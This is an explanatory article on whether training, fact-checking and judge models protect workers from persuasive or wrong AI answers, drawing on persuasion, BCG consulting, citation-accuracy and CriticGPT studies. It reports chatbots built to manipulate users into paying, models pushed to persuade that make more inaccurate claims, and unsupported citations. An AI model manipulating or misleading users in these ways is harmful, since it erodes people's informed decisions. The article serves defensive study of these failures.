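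The researchers randomly assigned 141 people to LLMimic and 133 to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, and another tried to get money by any means it could, without naming a cause. The third helped them choose a hotel in New York and promoted some hotels as "Featured". The participants knew they wouldn't lose real money. The table shows how many paid or picked the promoted hotel.

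| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 76% | 69% |
| Demand for money | 32% | 26% |
| Hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

In Fan and colleagues' study, the tutorial reduced the share of people who gave in by about a fifth, from 59% to 48%. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, they report an odds ratio of 0.58, meaning that the tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can fall by a larger percentage than the share does. The overall result just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.045). The effect isn't reliable for any of the three chatbots on its own, which isn't surprising with about 40 or 50 people in each group.

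The bigger problem is that honest persuasion also worked less well on the trainees. They were less likely to give to the charity, and the largest drop in persuasion was for the hotel assistant, which Fan and colleagues classed as ethical. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people resist legitimate advice as well as manipulation.

The amounts people paid are slightly more encouraging. Trainees who gave to the charity gave more than donors who had watched the video ($72 against $63), and trainees who paid the manipulative chatbot paid less ($43 against $61). Counting people who paid nothing, the charity got about $50 per trainee and $47 per video-watcher, while the manipulative chatbot got about $11 per trainee and $20 per video-watcher. If this pattern is real, the training protected people from the manipulative chatbot without reducing donations to the charity. But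 only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot, and people may be more generous with imaginary money.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. Trainees rated their knowledge of AI more highly than the video-watchers did, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trainees were not reliably more likely to agree that they notice when AI is influencing them. Asking staff whether they feel well informed after a course is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will resist a bad argument.

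### The BCG consultants who had a lesson did worse

Three years before these chatbot studies, the 2023 experiment at BCG gave some consultants a short lesson in writing prompts along with GPT-4. The overall success rate with GPT-4 was about 65%, but the rate differed between these consultants and those who had GPT-4 alone. The table combines the success rates from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute with figures from the experiment's report, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

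| Group | Consultants | Correct brand | Graders' score for coherence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and the lesson | 125 | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Consultants who had the lesson finished soonest and wrote the most coherent notes, but they were wrong most often. A chief executive reading the notes would have been most convinced by the group that made the most mistakes.

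This result doesn't show that training people to recognise persuasion backfires, because the lesson was about getting more out of GPT-4. It can't have covered the 14 persuasive tactics, because the researchers compiled that list afterwards from the conversations in this experiment. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups is also uncertain. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference of 10 or 11 points about 8% of the time.

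The lesson may still have improved the consultants' prompting. Another 385 consultants did product-development tasks that suited GPT-4 much better. Those with GPT-4 and the lesson scored 5.9 for quality, against 5.7 with GPT-4 alone and 4.4 without AI. Good prompting gets a better answer from a model that can do the task. When the model is wrong, good prompting may only make the wrong answer better written, and a consultant whose prompts have worked well before may be less inclined to check it.

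Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan more bluntly that consultants with GPT-4 did badly on the Kleding task because people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". If he is right, many of them never argued with GPT-4, so a course on how it argues wouldn't have helped them. Whether or not he is right, a company shouldn't count a course in prompt writing as a defence against wrong answers.

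### Suspicion and good judgment

Orchinik and Rand studied political questions on which reasonable people disagree, so they could count any smaller shift in opinion as protection. They note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Many questions at work have better and worse answers, and an employee who doesn't change their mind when the assistant is right also makes a mistake.

The warning in those experiments was also true, in that the researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds. The AI assistant a consultant uses at work usually has no such instruction, and if she finds that most of its answers are sound, she may stop taking the warning seriously.

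Training could make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right. An untrained consultant who accepts 90% of them, regardless of whether they are right, accepts 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. If training makes her equally suspicious of right and wrong answers, and she now accepts only 60%, she accepts 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. She avoids nine mistakes but rejects 21 more right answers, and 30% of the answers she accepts are still wrong.

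Suppose the training had instead taught her to tell right answers from wrong ones, so that she still accepted 90% of the right answers but only 60% of the wrong ones. She would keep all 63 right answers, and the share of wrong ones among those she accepts would fall from 30% to about 22%. The political experiments can't distinguish between these two outcomes. Their finding about trust can't either, because a person can go on trusting AI in general while resisting good and bad arguments alike.

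General suspicion can help, depending on what the employee does after rejecting an answer. On the Kleding task, consultants without AI were right more often than those with it, so a consultant who distrusted GPT-4 and did the work herself would probably have done better than one who used it. On the product-development tasks, the same distrust would have hurt her performance, since consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

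*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* takes its title from the difficulty of knowing in advance which tasks a model will do well. A model can do one task well and another badly even though both look equally hard to a professional. Warning her that all AI answers may be biased doesn't help her tell the two tasks apart.

Training people to recognise specific tactics might work better, but honest answers use many of the same tactics, so an employee who learns to distrust them will also distrust some correct answers. Once she spots flattery, she may also feel she has finished checking and miss something the answer left out, such as a remark from an interview. A useful course would therefore need practice on real answers, some right and some wrong, with feedback when employees trust a wrong answer or reject a right one.

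### Does training last?

The experiments tested people soon after they were warned or trained. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message followed within 15 minutes of the warning. Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning just before the chat, and LLMimic's trainees used their chatbot in the same session as the training. Fan and colleagues call for longer studies to test whether the effect lasts. An employee trained in January will still be using her AI assistant in June, probably while distracted, and the older experiments found that distraction could eliminate a warning's effect within minutes.

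The best guide to the effects of training over months comes from research on phishing. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers train staff to recognise them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment at a large healthcare organisation. The researchers sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. They studied both the yearly security course and embedded training, in which an employee who falls for a fake email gets a lesson on the spot.

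Ho and colleagues concluded that this training was of limited value. In *Phishing Training Falls Short*, Witts reports from their conference talk that it reduced phishing rates by just 1.7%. The researchers advise organisations not to expect much protection from the training employers commonly deliver today, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*. This leaves open whether better training would protect people more.

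Phishing should in some ways be easier to train people against than persuasive AI answers. A phishing email is entirely fraudulent, so an employee loses nothing by ignoring it, but an AI answer may be mostly right and worth keeping. Employees also know that phishers are trying to cheat them. If months of training barely helped against phishing, a single workshop on a chatbot's rhetoric will probably have little effect by the following year.

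But a company can time warnings more easily with chatbots than with email. It knows when an employee opens the assistant, so it can show her a warning then, much as Orchinik and Rand did, or have a second model issue one when a reply looks suspect. Orchinik and Rand tested one conversation per person, though, and people may stop reading a notice they see forty times a week. Asking the employee to type a provisional answer before the assistant's appears might remain effective for longer, because she has to think about the question to do it.

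### The legal duty to train staff

From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy" for their work with those systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage companies to provide AI literacy training. An employer's obligations therefore depend on which wording is currently in force.

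The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. It doesn't specifically require staff to practise resisting a persuasive wrong answer. Fan and colleagues found that the people who rated their knowledge of AI highest were no harder to persuade, and an employer could find the same even after a course that improves everyone's knowledge.

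## Does checking facts outside the chat work?

The BCG researchers advise a consultant who distrusts an answer to check it outside the chat, against sources that the model didn't write. For a short recommendation, she can split the answer into separate claims, mark those that the decision depends on, check each of these against a source the model didn't choose, redo the calculations, and write down the results before returning to the chat.

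### Checking a recommendation claim by claim

Suppose an assistant sends her this note about Kleding, with invented figures:

> Kleding should invest in the women's brand. Its revenue grew by 8% last year, from €50 million to €54 million, while the men's brand grew by only 7%. Shop managers report strong demand for the women's range. Analysts expect the women's clothing market to grow by 4% a year.

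She first splits the note into claims that can each be true or false. Its second sentence contains three: the two revenue figures, the percentage calculated from them, and the growth of the men's brand. In *DeepFact*, a study of how to check long AI-written research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) don't count a sentence as supported if any part of it fails. She should also write down what the note assumes, which here is that the growth came from ordinary sales and not a one-off event.

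Next, she asks whether she would still recommend the women's brand if each claim, taken alone, were false. She can probably check the market forecast later, because the women's brand could be the best choice even in a slow market.

She then checks the other claims against the spreadsheet and the interviews, not the model's summary of them. She also redoes the arithmetic. An extra €4 million is 8% of €50 million, so the growth figure is right. But one manager mentions a clearance sale in an interview, and the monthly figures show that it brought in €3 million. Without the sale, revenue would have grown by €1 million, or 2%.

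| Claim | Does the decision depend on it? | Where she looks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's revenue rose from €50 million to €54 million | Yes | Spreadsheet | Supported |
| That is a rise of 8% | Yes | Her own calculation | Supported |
| Men's revenue rose by 7% | Yes | Spreadsheet, her own calculation | Supported |
| Shop managers report strong demand | Yes | Interviews | Supported |
| The growth came from ordinary sales (unstated) | Yes | Interviews, monthly figures | Contradicted: 2% without the sale |
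| The market will grow by 4% a year | No | Industry forecasts | Not checked |

Every stated claim she checked is true, but the case for the women's brand no longer holds. She noticed only because she had written down an assumption and read the interviews. If she had only checked the note sentence by sentence, she would have approved it.

She records all this before typing anything to the model, so its next reply can't change what she found. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Writing down her result first probably helps in the same way.

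### Why the model shouldn't supply the evidence

Asking the assistant for more evidence is risky, although it would be quicker than checking outside the chat. The political experiments that Kobi Hackenburg led with Rand and colleagues show why. 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which of 707 positions to argue for, and measured how far people's opinions moved compared with those of a control group.

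The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold.

The models received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling them to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made them less accurate. With this instruction, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

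The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. In the version of the paper that Rand and colleagues prepared for *Science*, such a chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all the chatbots tested was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The combined chatbot would therefore make nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

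The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its answers contained more false claims but were no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model made to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

These models were instructed to persuade, which office assistants usually aren't. Not all training made them less accurate, either. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate and no more persuasive. But GPT-4 also added statistics when the BCG consultants challenged it, and a consultant who asks for more evidence in the chat may get a longer list of claims that are less reliable on average.

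It isn't too late for the consultant to check after she has been swayed. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The models could raise belief in a theory substantially as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. The researchers supplied that correction, but the consultant would have to find one herself.

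### Do the cited sources support the claims?

Many assistants now search the web and attach links to what they write. The model picks the pages and writes the sentences that describe them, so the links are not a fully independent check.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with links, using research questions from two public test sets. They retrieved each linked page and asked a judge model whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A user who clicks a link can easily mistake finding a relevant page for checking the claim.

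A claim failed if the linked page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. True claims with the wrong link therefore also failed, so the failure rate isn't the share of claims that were false. The researchers also assumed that a link at the end of a passage covered every sentence before it that had no link of its own, though the model may not have used links that way. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

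The effect of longer searches is harder to attribute to other causes, because Onweller and colleagues ran the same two models with the same method and changed only how much research they could do. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools twice, the pages it linked to supported 79% of its claims, compared with 17% when it could use them 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. A report based on more searching looks more thorough, but in this test its links supported a smaller share of its claims.

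Other measurements are more favourable. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on a set of PhD-level research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research tool to 94% for Claude with search. On another set, taken from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Results vary so much with the model, the task and the strictness of the judge that a company can't assume any one figure applies to its own assistant.

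Even a linked source that supports the AI's claim may be poor. Huang and colleagues point out that a cited paper can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. When the decision depends on a claim, the consultant should open the link and also look for a source of her own.

### How well do people check claims?

The experiments on people who check claims mostly compare help from source passages with help from an AI model's explanation of whether the claim is true.

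Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were true. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw ten Wikipedia passages and 74% for those who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT. Checking a claim took about one minute with the explanation and about two and a half with the passages.

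ChatGPT was wrong about some of the claims, though, and people who read only its explanation judged those claims correctly just 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the same claims, people who read only the passages were right 54% of the time, and people who read both were right 43% of the time. Each group had only 16 people, so the gap between 54% and 43% could be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that adding an AI explanation to a source makes the check safer.

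DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found a similar problem with political news. A language model identified 90% of false headlines, but seeing its fact-checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas seeing human fact-checks did. When the model mislabelled a true headline as false, people believed it less.

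Both experiments used models from 2023, but the problem has persisted since then. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had apparently extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third read an explanation by a language model.

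Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but they made different mistakes. People with the AI explanation accepted 86.5 of every 100 answers and judged 80.8 correctly. Since 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, they must have accepted about 69 of the 70 right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table.

| What people could read | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
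|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 40% |

The explanation group looks nearly as good as the others only because most of the answers were right. It did far worse at spotting wrong answers, which is what matters to someone whose job is to find mistakes. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. A model with neutral instructions might therefore have misled people less, but an assistant that defends its own answer in a chat does much the same thing as the model in this experiment.

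Jain and colleagues tested more kinds of help for people checking sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They compared results on 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure of its own verdict. People were right 69% of the time without help and 73% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people if the verdict was wrong. The quotations alone improved accuracy when the verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

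Practice improved accuracy more than any of this help did. In a later round with the same pool of people, accuracy without help on the full set of sentences was 83%, up from 75%. The quotations no longer improved their results, and showing them the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. This supports giving staff practice on real answers.

### Do people check at all?

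In these experiments, the researchers put the evidence in front of people or told them to look for it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), by Warren and colleagues, notes that few people in earlier studies inspected the sources behind an AI answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that in Warren and colleagues' own experiment, people who said they relied more on the AI system made more use of its explanations, while those who relied on it less made more use of the evidence. So people who rely heavily on AI may be the least likely to look at the sources, even though they most need to.

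Some checks also aren't independent of the chatbot being checked. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still accepted wrong answers, and some checked an answer with the same chatbot that gave it. Participants who visited more web pages weren't more accurate. A company that counts how often its staff click on sources would therefore learn little about whether they catch mistakes. It would learn more by asking them to record which sentence in the source supports the claim.

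### Can software check the claims instead?

The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues trained follows almost the same steps as the consultant. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

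The fact-checker's mistakes are also somewhat predictable. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of runs that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. Having people who could see the quotations decide those sentences by majority vote raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

Political claims have been harder for software to check. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from true to "pants on fire". They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing a label and applying it wrongly. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and web search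 helped only moderately. When the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model scored 0.90.

That last result is less impressive because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the answer. The experiment still shows how much a model's accuracy depends on finding the right document, and a company that keeps its audited accounts in one searchable place has a similar advantage. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how well current ones do.

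A more recent test shows that an AI checker can also flag many true claims as misleading. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 mini estimate how misleading PolitiFact claims were. With one cut-off, it caught 92% of the false or mostly false claims but cleared only 52% of the true or mostly true ones. If it had the same accuracy on a business report with 18 true claims and 2 false ones, it would usually flag both false claims, along with about nine true ones.

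A consultant who trusted those flags would throw out half of a good report. But if she used them only to decide what to check herself, she would look up about 11 claims instead of 20, with roughly a 15% chance that a false one slipped through. Claims in a business report may be easier or harder to check than political ones, so she would need to try the tool on reports whose mistakes she already knows.

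### How many claims should she check?

Suppose a report contains 20 claims, 2 of them false, and the consultant checks 5 at random. She misses both false claims if they are among the 15 she leaves out. The chance that one false claim is among those 15 is 15 in 20, and the chance that the other is too is then 14 in 19:

15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 55%

If two of 20 claims are wrong, a reader who checks five at random will more likely than not find nothing wrong. If she checks 10, the chance of missing both errors is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%. She has to check 16 to get that chance below 5%.

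This assumes that she recognises a false claim whenever she checks one. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article caught about 74% of the wrong answers. If she catches mistakes at that rate, she has a 39% chance of finding neither mistake when she checks 10 claims.

This is why she marks the claims that matter as part of the method. If the recommendation depends on 6 of the 20 claims, she can check all 6. If she picked 6 of the 20 at random instead, she would have only a 30% chance of checking any particular false one. Random checks are more useful to a manager who wants to estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes across many reports.

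Checking also takes up time that the assistant was supposed to save. In the study by Si and colleagues, people with Wikipedia passages needed two and a half minutes per claim. At that speed, checking 20 claims takes 50 minutes. On the Kleding task, consultants with GPT-4 alone finished seven minutes sooner than those without AI, which is enough time to check about three claims. Reports by AI research tools are much longer. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), reports by Google's tool contained an average of 111 citations that supported their claims, and confirming just these at the same speed would take more than four and a half hours.

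Specialist claims can take even longer to check. Huang and colleagues report that a single one can take hours, and that even experts often get it wrong. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on their own fields, including some claims with known answers. The specialists were right about only 60.8% of the claims with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in four out of five of these, so at least about half of the specialists' mistakes must have been on claims with planted errors.

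The same specialists reached 90.9% after four rounds in which AI checkers disputed some of the recorded verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided who was right. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra time they had with the claims. But comparing two pieces of evidence is easier than finding the right one among thousands of papers, so a tool that searches for evidence may help experts even if they shouldn't rely on its verdict.

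### Misleading facts and open questions

A claim-by-claim check can confirm every sentence of an answer that misleads by what it leaves out. This was the problem in the Kleding case. The remedy is to search for evidence against the recommendation as well as for its claims. The consultant could look through the interviews for the strongest argument for the men's brand, which the assistant's note about the women's brand did not need to include.

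Search tools can make this harder. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the software chose passages that shared words with the answer. A manager's remark about getting rid of old stock may share no words with a sentence about 8% growth, so such a tool could easily miss it. When the answers were lists or summaries rather than single facts, people given the full article judged them more accurately than people given the AI explanation, and probably more accurately than people given the passages. If a recommendation draws on a few short interviews, it is safer to read them all.

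Some questions have no source to check. The interviews can show that a clearance sale inflated last year's growth, but no document shows how much revenue the men's brand will earn from an investment that Kleding hasn't made yet. The chief executive may also prefer a smaller, safer gain to a larger, riskier one, and that is his decision.

The consultant can still tell him what the recommendation depends on. In the invented example, the women's brand grew by 2% without the sale and the men's brand by 7%. If he wants to back the faster-growing brand, he should choose the women's brand only if he has reason to expect its ordinary sales to grow by more than 7%. He may know of a reason that appears in neither the spreadsheet nor the interviews, such as a new shop or a rival about to close.

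## How does a judge model check another model's answers?

A judge model can do part of the consultant's checking, or at least show her where to look. It is usually an ordinary language model, much like the one that wrote the answer, with instructions to assess work.

### One check from start to finish

In one example, a consultant objects that a clearance sale produced most of the women's brand's 8% growth. GPT-4 thanks the consultant, provides a five-year sales table, and adds that the women's brand will clearly bring the best return.

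Software now assembles the judge model's prompt from the chief executive's question, GPT-4's note, the exchange that followed, the spreadsheet, the interviews and a list of written criteria. Without the interviews, the judge could only assess whether the note was plausible and well argued, and the note is both. The judge also needs the exchange to assess how GPT-4 dealt with the objection.

Following the prompt, the judge model gives a verdict on each criterion and quotes a passage from the answer and one from the source that supports or contradicts it. The consultant can look up a quotation in seconds, but a complaint that the note lacks depth would save her no work. The criteria and verdicts for this case might look like this.

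| The answer should... | Verdict | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give figures that match the spreadsheet, and calculate correctly from them | Met | €50 million to €54 million is a rise of 8% |
| Mention the strongest evidence in the interviews against its recommendation | Not met | The note omits a manager's remark about the clearance sale |
| Claim no more certainty than its sources support | Not met | Neither document shows that the women's brand "will clearly" do best |
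| Meet a challenge with new evidence on the disputed point, or show that the recommendation doesn't depend on it | Not met | The five-year table doesn't separate out the clearance sale |
| Adopt the user's view only if the sources support it | Doesn't apply | GPT-4 kept its recommendation |

The criterion on certainty allows a confident tone when the evidence in the case supports the claim. GPT-4 can state flatly that revenue grew by 8%, because the spreadsheet shows it, but a promise about future returns would fail the criterion because nothing in the case could establish it.

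The wording on challenges allows a model to stand by its answer when it is right to, as GPT-4 was when the consultant only corrected the growth figure from 9% to 8%. The last criterion checks for sycophancy, which here would mean GPT-4 dropping a sound recommendation just because the consultant objected.

A person or a program then has to act on the verdicts. The consultant could reopen the interviews, or software could send the objections back to GPT-4 for a rewrite. A manager could also collect verdicts from many chats to find out which kinds of question lead to bad answers. Walsh doesn't say which of these the BCG researchers have in mind.

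### Scores, choices and critiques

Researchers first used judge models widely to rank chatbots, not to protect users. Most existing tests asked for short answers that a program could mark, so they were little help in assessing a chatbot that writes travel blogs or explains economics. Human raters could assess such answers, but they were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and other models rate the answers instead, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They described judges that score a single answer, choose between two, or compare an answer with a reference solution.

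A single score suits everyday work, because there is usually only one answer to check. But a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't show the consultant what is wrong with the answer. Zheng and colleagues also warn that scores may shift when the judge model changes. In *DRACO* (2026), a test of AI research tools built from real requests to Perplexity, three judge models gave the same tool average scores of 50, 71 and 76 out of 100. The judges agreed on the order of the best four tools but not on the full ranking. A company that accepted only answers scoring above 60 would need a new threshold every time it changed its judge.

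A judge that chooses between two answers doesn't need a stable scoring scale, and it may detect differences too small to change a score. But it needs a second answer, and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for 10 answers to 190 for 20. The judge may also favour whichever answer comes first or second, which is called position bias. To counter this, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Pairwise comparison doesn't help if both answers recommend the wrong brand.

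The simplest method is to compare the answer with a reference answer. The judge in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) receives a question, a response and the correct answer, and returns 1 if the response is accurate and 0 if it isn't, without explanation. A company can use a judge like this to test its assistant on old cases, but the consultant can't use it to check GPT-4's answer on a new case because she doesn't have the correct answer.

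Some researchers combine these forms. *CompareDR* (2026), for example, assesses AI research reports one at a time and then compares them in pairs.

### Training a model to write critiques

A written critique is closest to what the BCG researchers proposed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, mainly of computer code. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files in one safe folder. CriticGPT quoted the line that checked the folder's name and explained that someone could get round the check by giving another folder a similar name.

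To train CriticGPT, researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could see whether a critique had found it. Raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained without the inserted bugs performed much worse. So even experienced people find it hard to judge a critique unless they already know what is wrong with the answer.

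McAleese and colleagues also found that a critique listing more problems was more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary ones. They built a way to adjust this balance. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + (length setting × number of passages quoted)

A higher length setting favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would help human reviewers most. The best setting presumably depends on how much harm a missed mistake does and how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm.

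A critique can also make the best case for a different answer. In the Kleding case, this would be more useful than a list of errors because the figures in the note were right. But a model told to argue for the men's brand will produce an argument even when the women's brand is the better choice. The consultant should therefore judge the counterargument by its content, such as the remark about the clearance sale, and not treat its existence as a sign that the recommendation is wrong.

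### Before delivery, during the chat or afterwards?

A company can have the judge review each answer before the user sees it, advise the user during the conversation, or go through a sample of logged answers later.

| When the judge works | Delay | Cost | If it misses a flaw | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The user waits for the review and any rewrite | One review per answer, plus rewrites | The user may trust the flawed answer more because of the review | The system withholds a sound answer or makes it worse |
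| During the chat | None for the answer, but the advice comes later | One review per answer, plus the user's time | The user may take silence for approval | The user wastes time or drops a sound answer |
| Afterwards, on a sample | None | Only the sampled answers | The company thinks its assistant is better than it is | The company thinks its assistant is worse than it is |

A judge model can stop a bad answer from reaching anyone only if it reviews the answer before delivery. This makes users wait, which matters less for long reports than for chat. The systems that *DRACO* tested took between about 3 and 30 minutes to write a report, so many users wouldn't mind another minute or two, though a consultant who expects a chat reply within seconds probably would.

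When a judge model advises the user during the chat, she can overrule it. This limits the harm from a false alarm, as long as she has the knowledge and patience to assess the advice. But the advice may arrive after she has read the answer and started to believe it.

The cost of each review depends on what the judge reads and writes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) estimates that having a model write out a rating or critique costs roughly 10 to 100 times as much as having it only read the answer. The cheaper method calculates a number from the probabilities the judge gives to possible next words as it reads. The number doesn't explain what is wrong with an answer, but a company could use it to decide which answers to critique in full.

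Reading the sources can take far more computation than reading the answer. In the *DRACO* tests, Perplexity's best system took in about 780,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each report of about 8,800 tokens. A judge that read only the report would have about 1% as much to read, but it couldn't tell whether the sources supported the claims. A judge that repeated the research might cost about as much as producing the original report. A sensible compromise is to give the judge the report and the passages it cites, although the judge would then miss anything relevant that the report didn't cite.

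Sampling is much cheaper. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and each review costs 2 cents. Reviewing them all costs $200 a day, and reviewing 200 at random costs $4. If 1% of the answers have the same flaw, the sample will contain two of them on average, though there is a 13% chance that it contains none. By the time the sample is reviewed, all 100 flawed answers have reached users. The company can then fix the assistant, but the consultant may already have sent her note to the chief executive.

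OpenAI has tried something similar on ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review many answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. Whenever it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem was serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

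The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already picked out, and its critique may have swayed the reviewers. CriticGPT still led them to serious problems that the first rater had missed, but it also raised about three minor or mistaken objections for every serious one. Reviewers checking old training data can tolerate that, but a company that used the same critic to block answers before delivery would hold back many good ones.

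### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Microsoft has built judge models into Researcher, a workplace tool in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researcher searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports with citations. In March 2026 Microsoft added two features, Critique and Council, and explained them in the Copilot blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

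Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes how Critique uses two models to produce a report. One of OpenAI's GPT models plans the work, searches for material and writes a draft. Before the user gets the report, Anthropic's Claude reviews whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers everything the user asked for, and whether each important claim has a precise citation to a reliable source.

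Claude also produces the improved report. The blog post says the aim is to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but a reviewer that rewrites the text has more power than one that only lists objections. If the reviewer cuts a correct claim, a user who reads only the final version won't know the claim was there.

Council leaves the decision to the user. A GPT model and a Claude model each research the question and write a full report at the same time. A separate judge model then compares the reports and writes what Microsoft calls a "cover letter", which sets out where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found. The user keeps both reports, so she can check the cover letter against them. This means more reading for her, and Microsoft has to pay for two reports and a comparison. If both models missed the clearance sale, the cover letter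 would list the women's brand as a point of agreement.

### Did Critique improve the reports?

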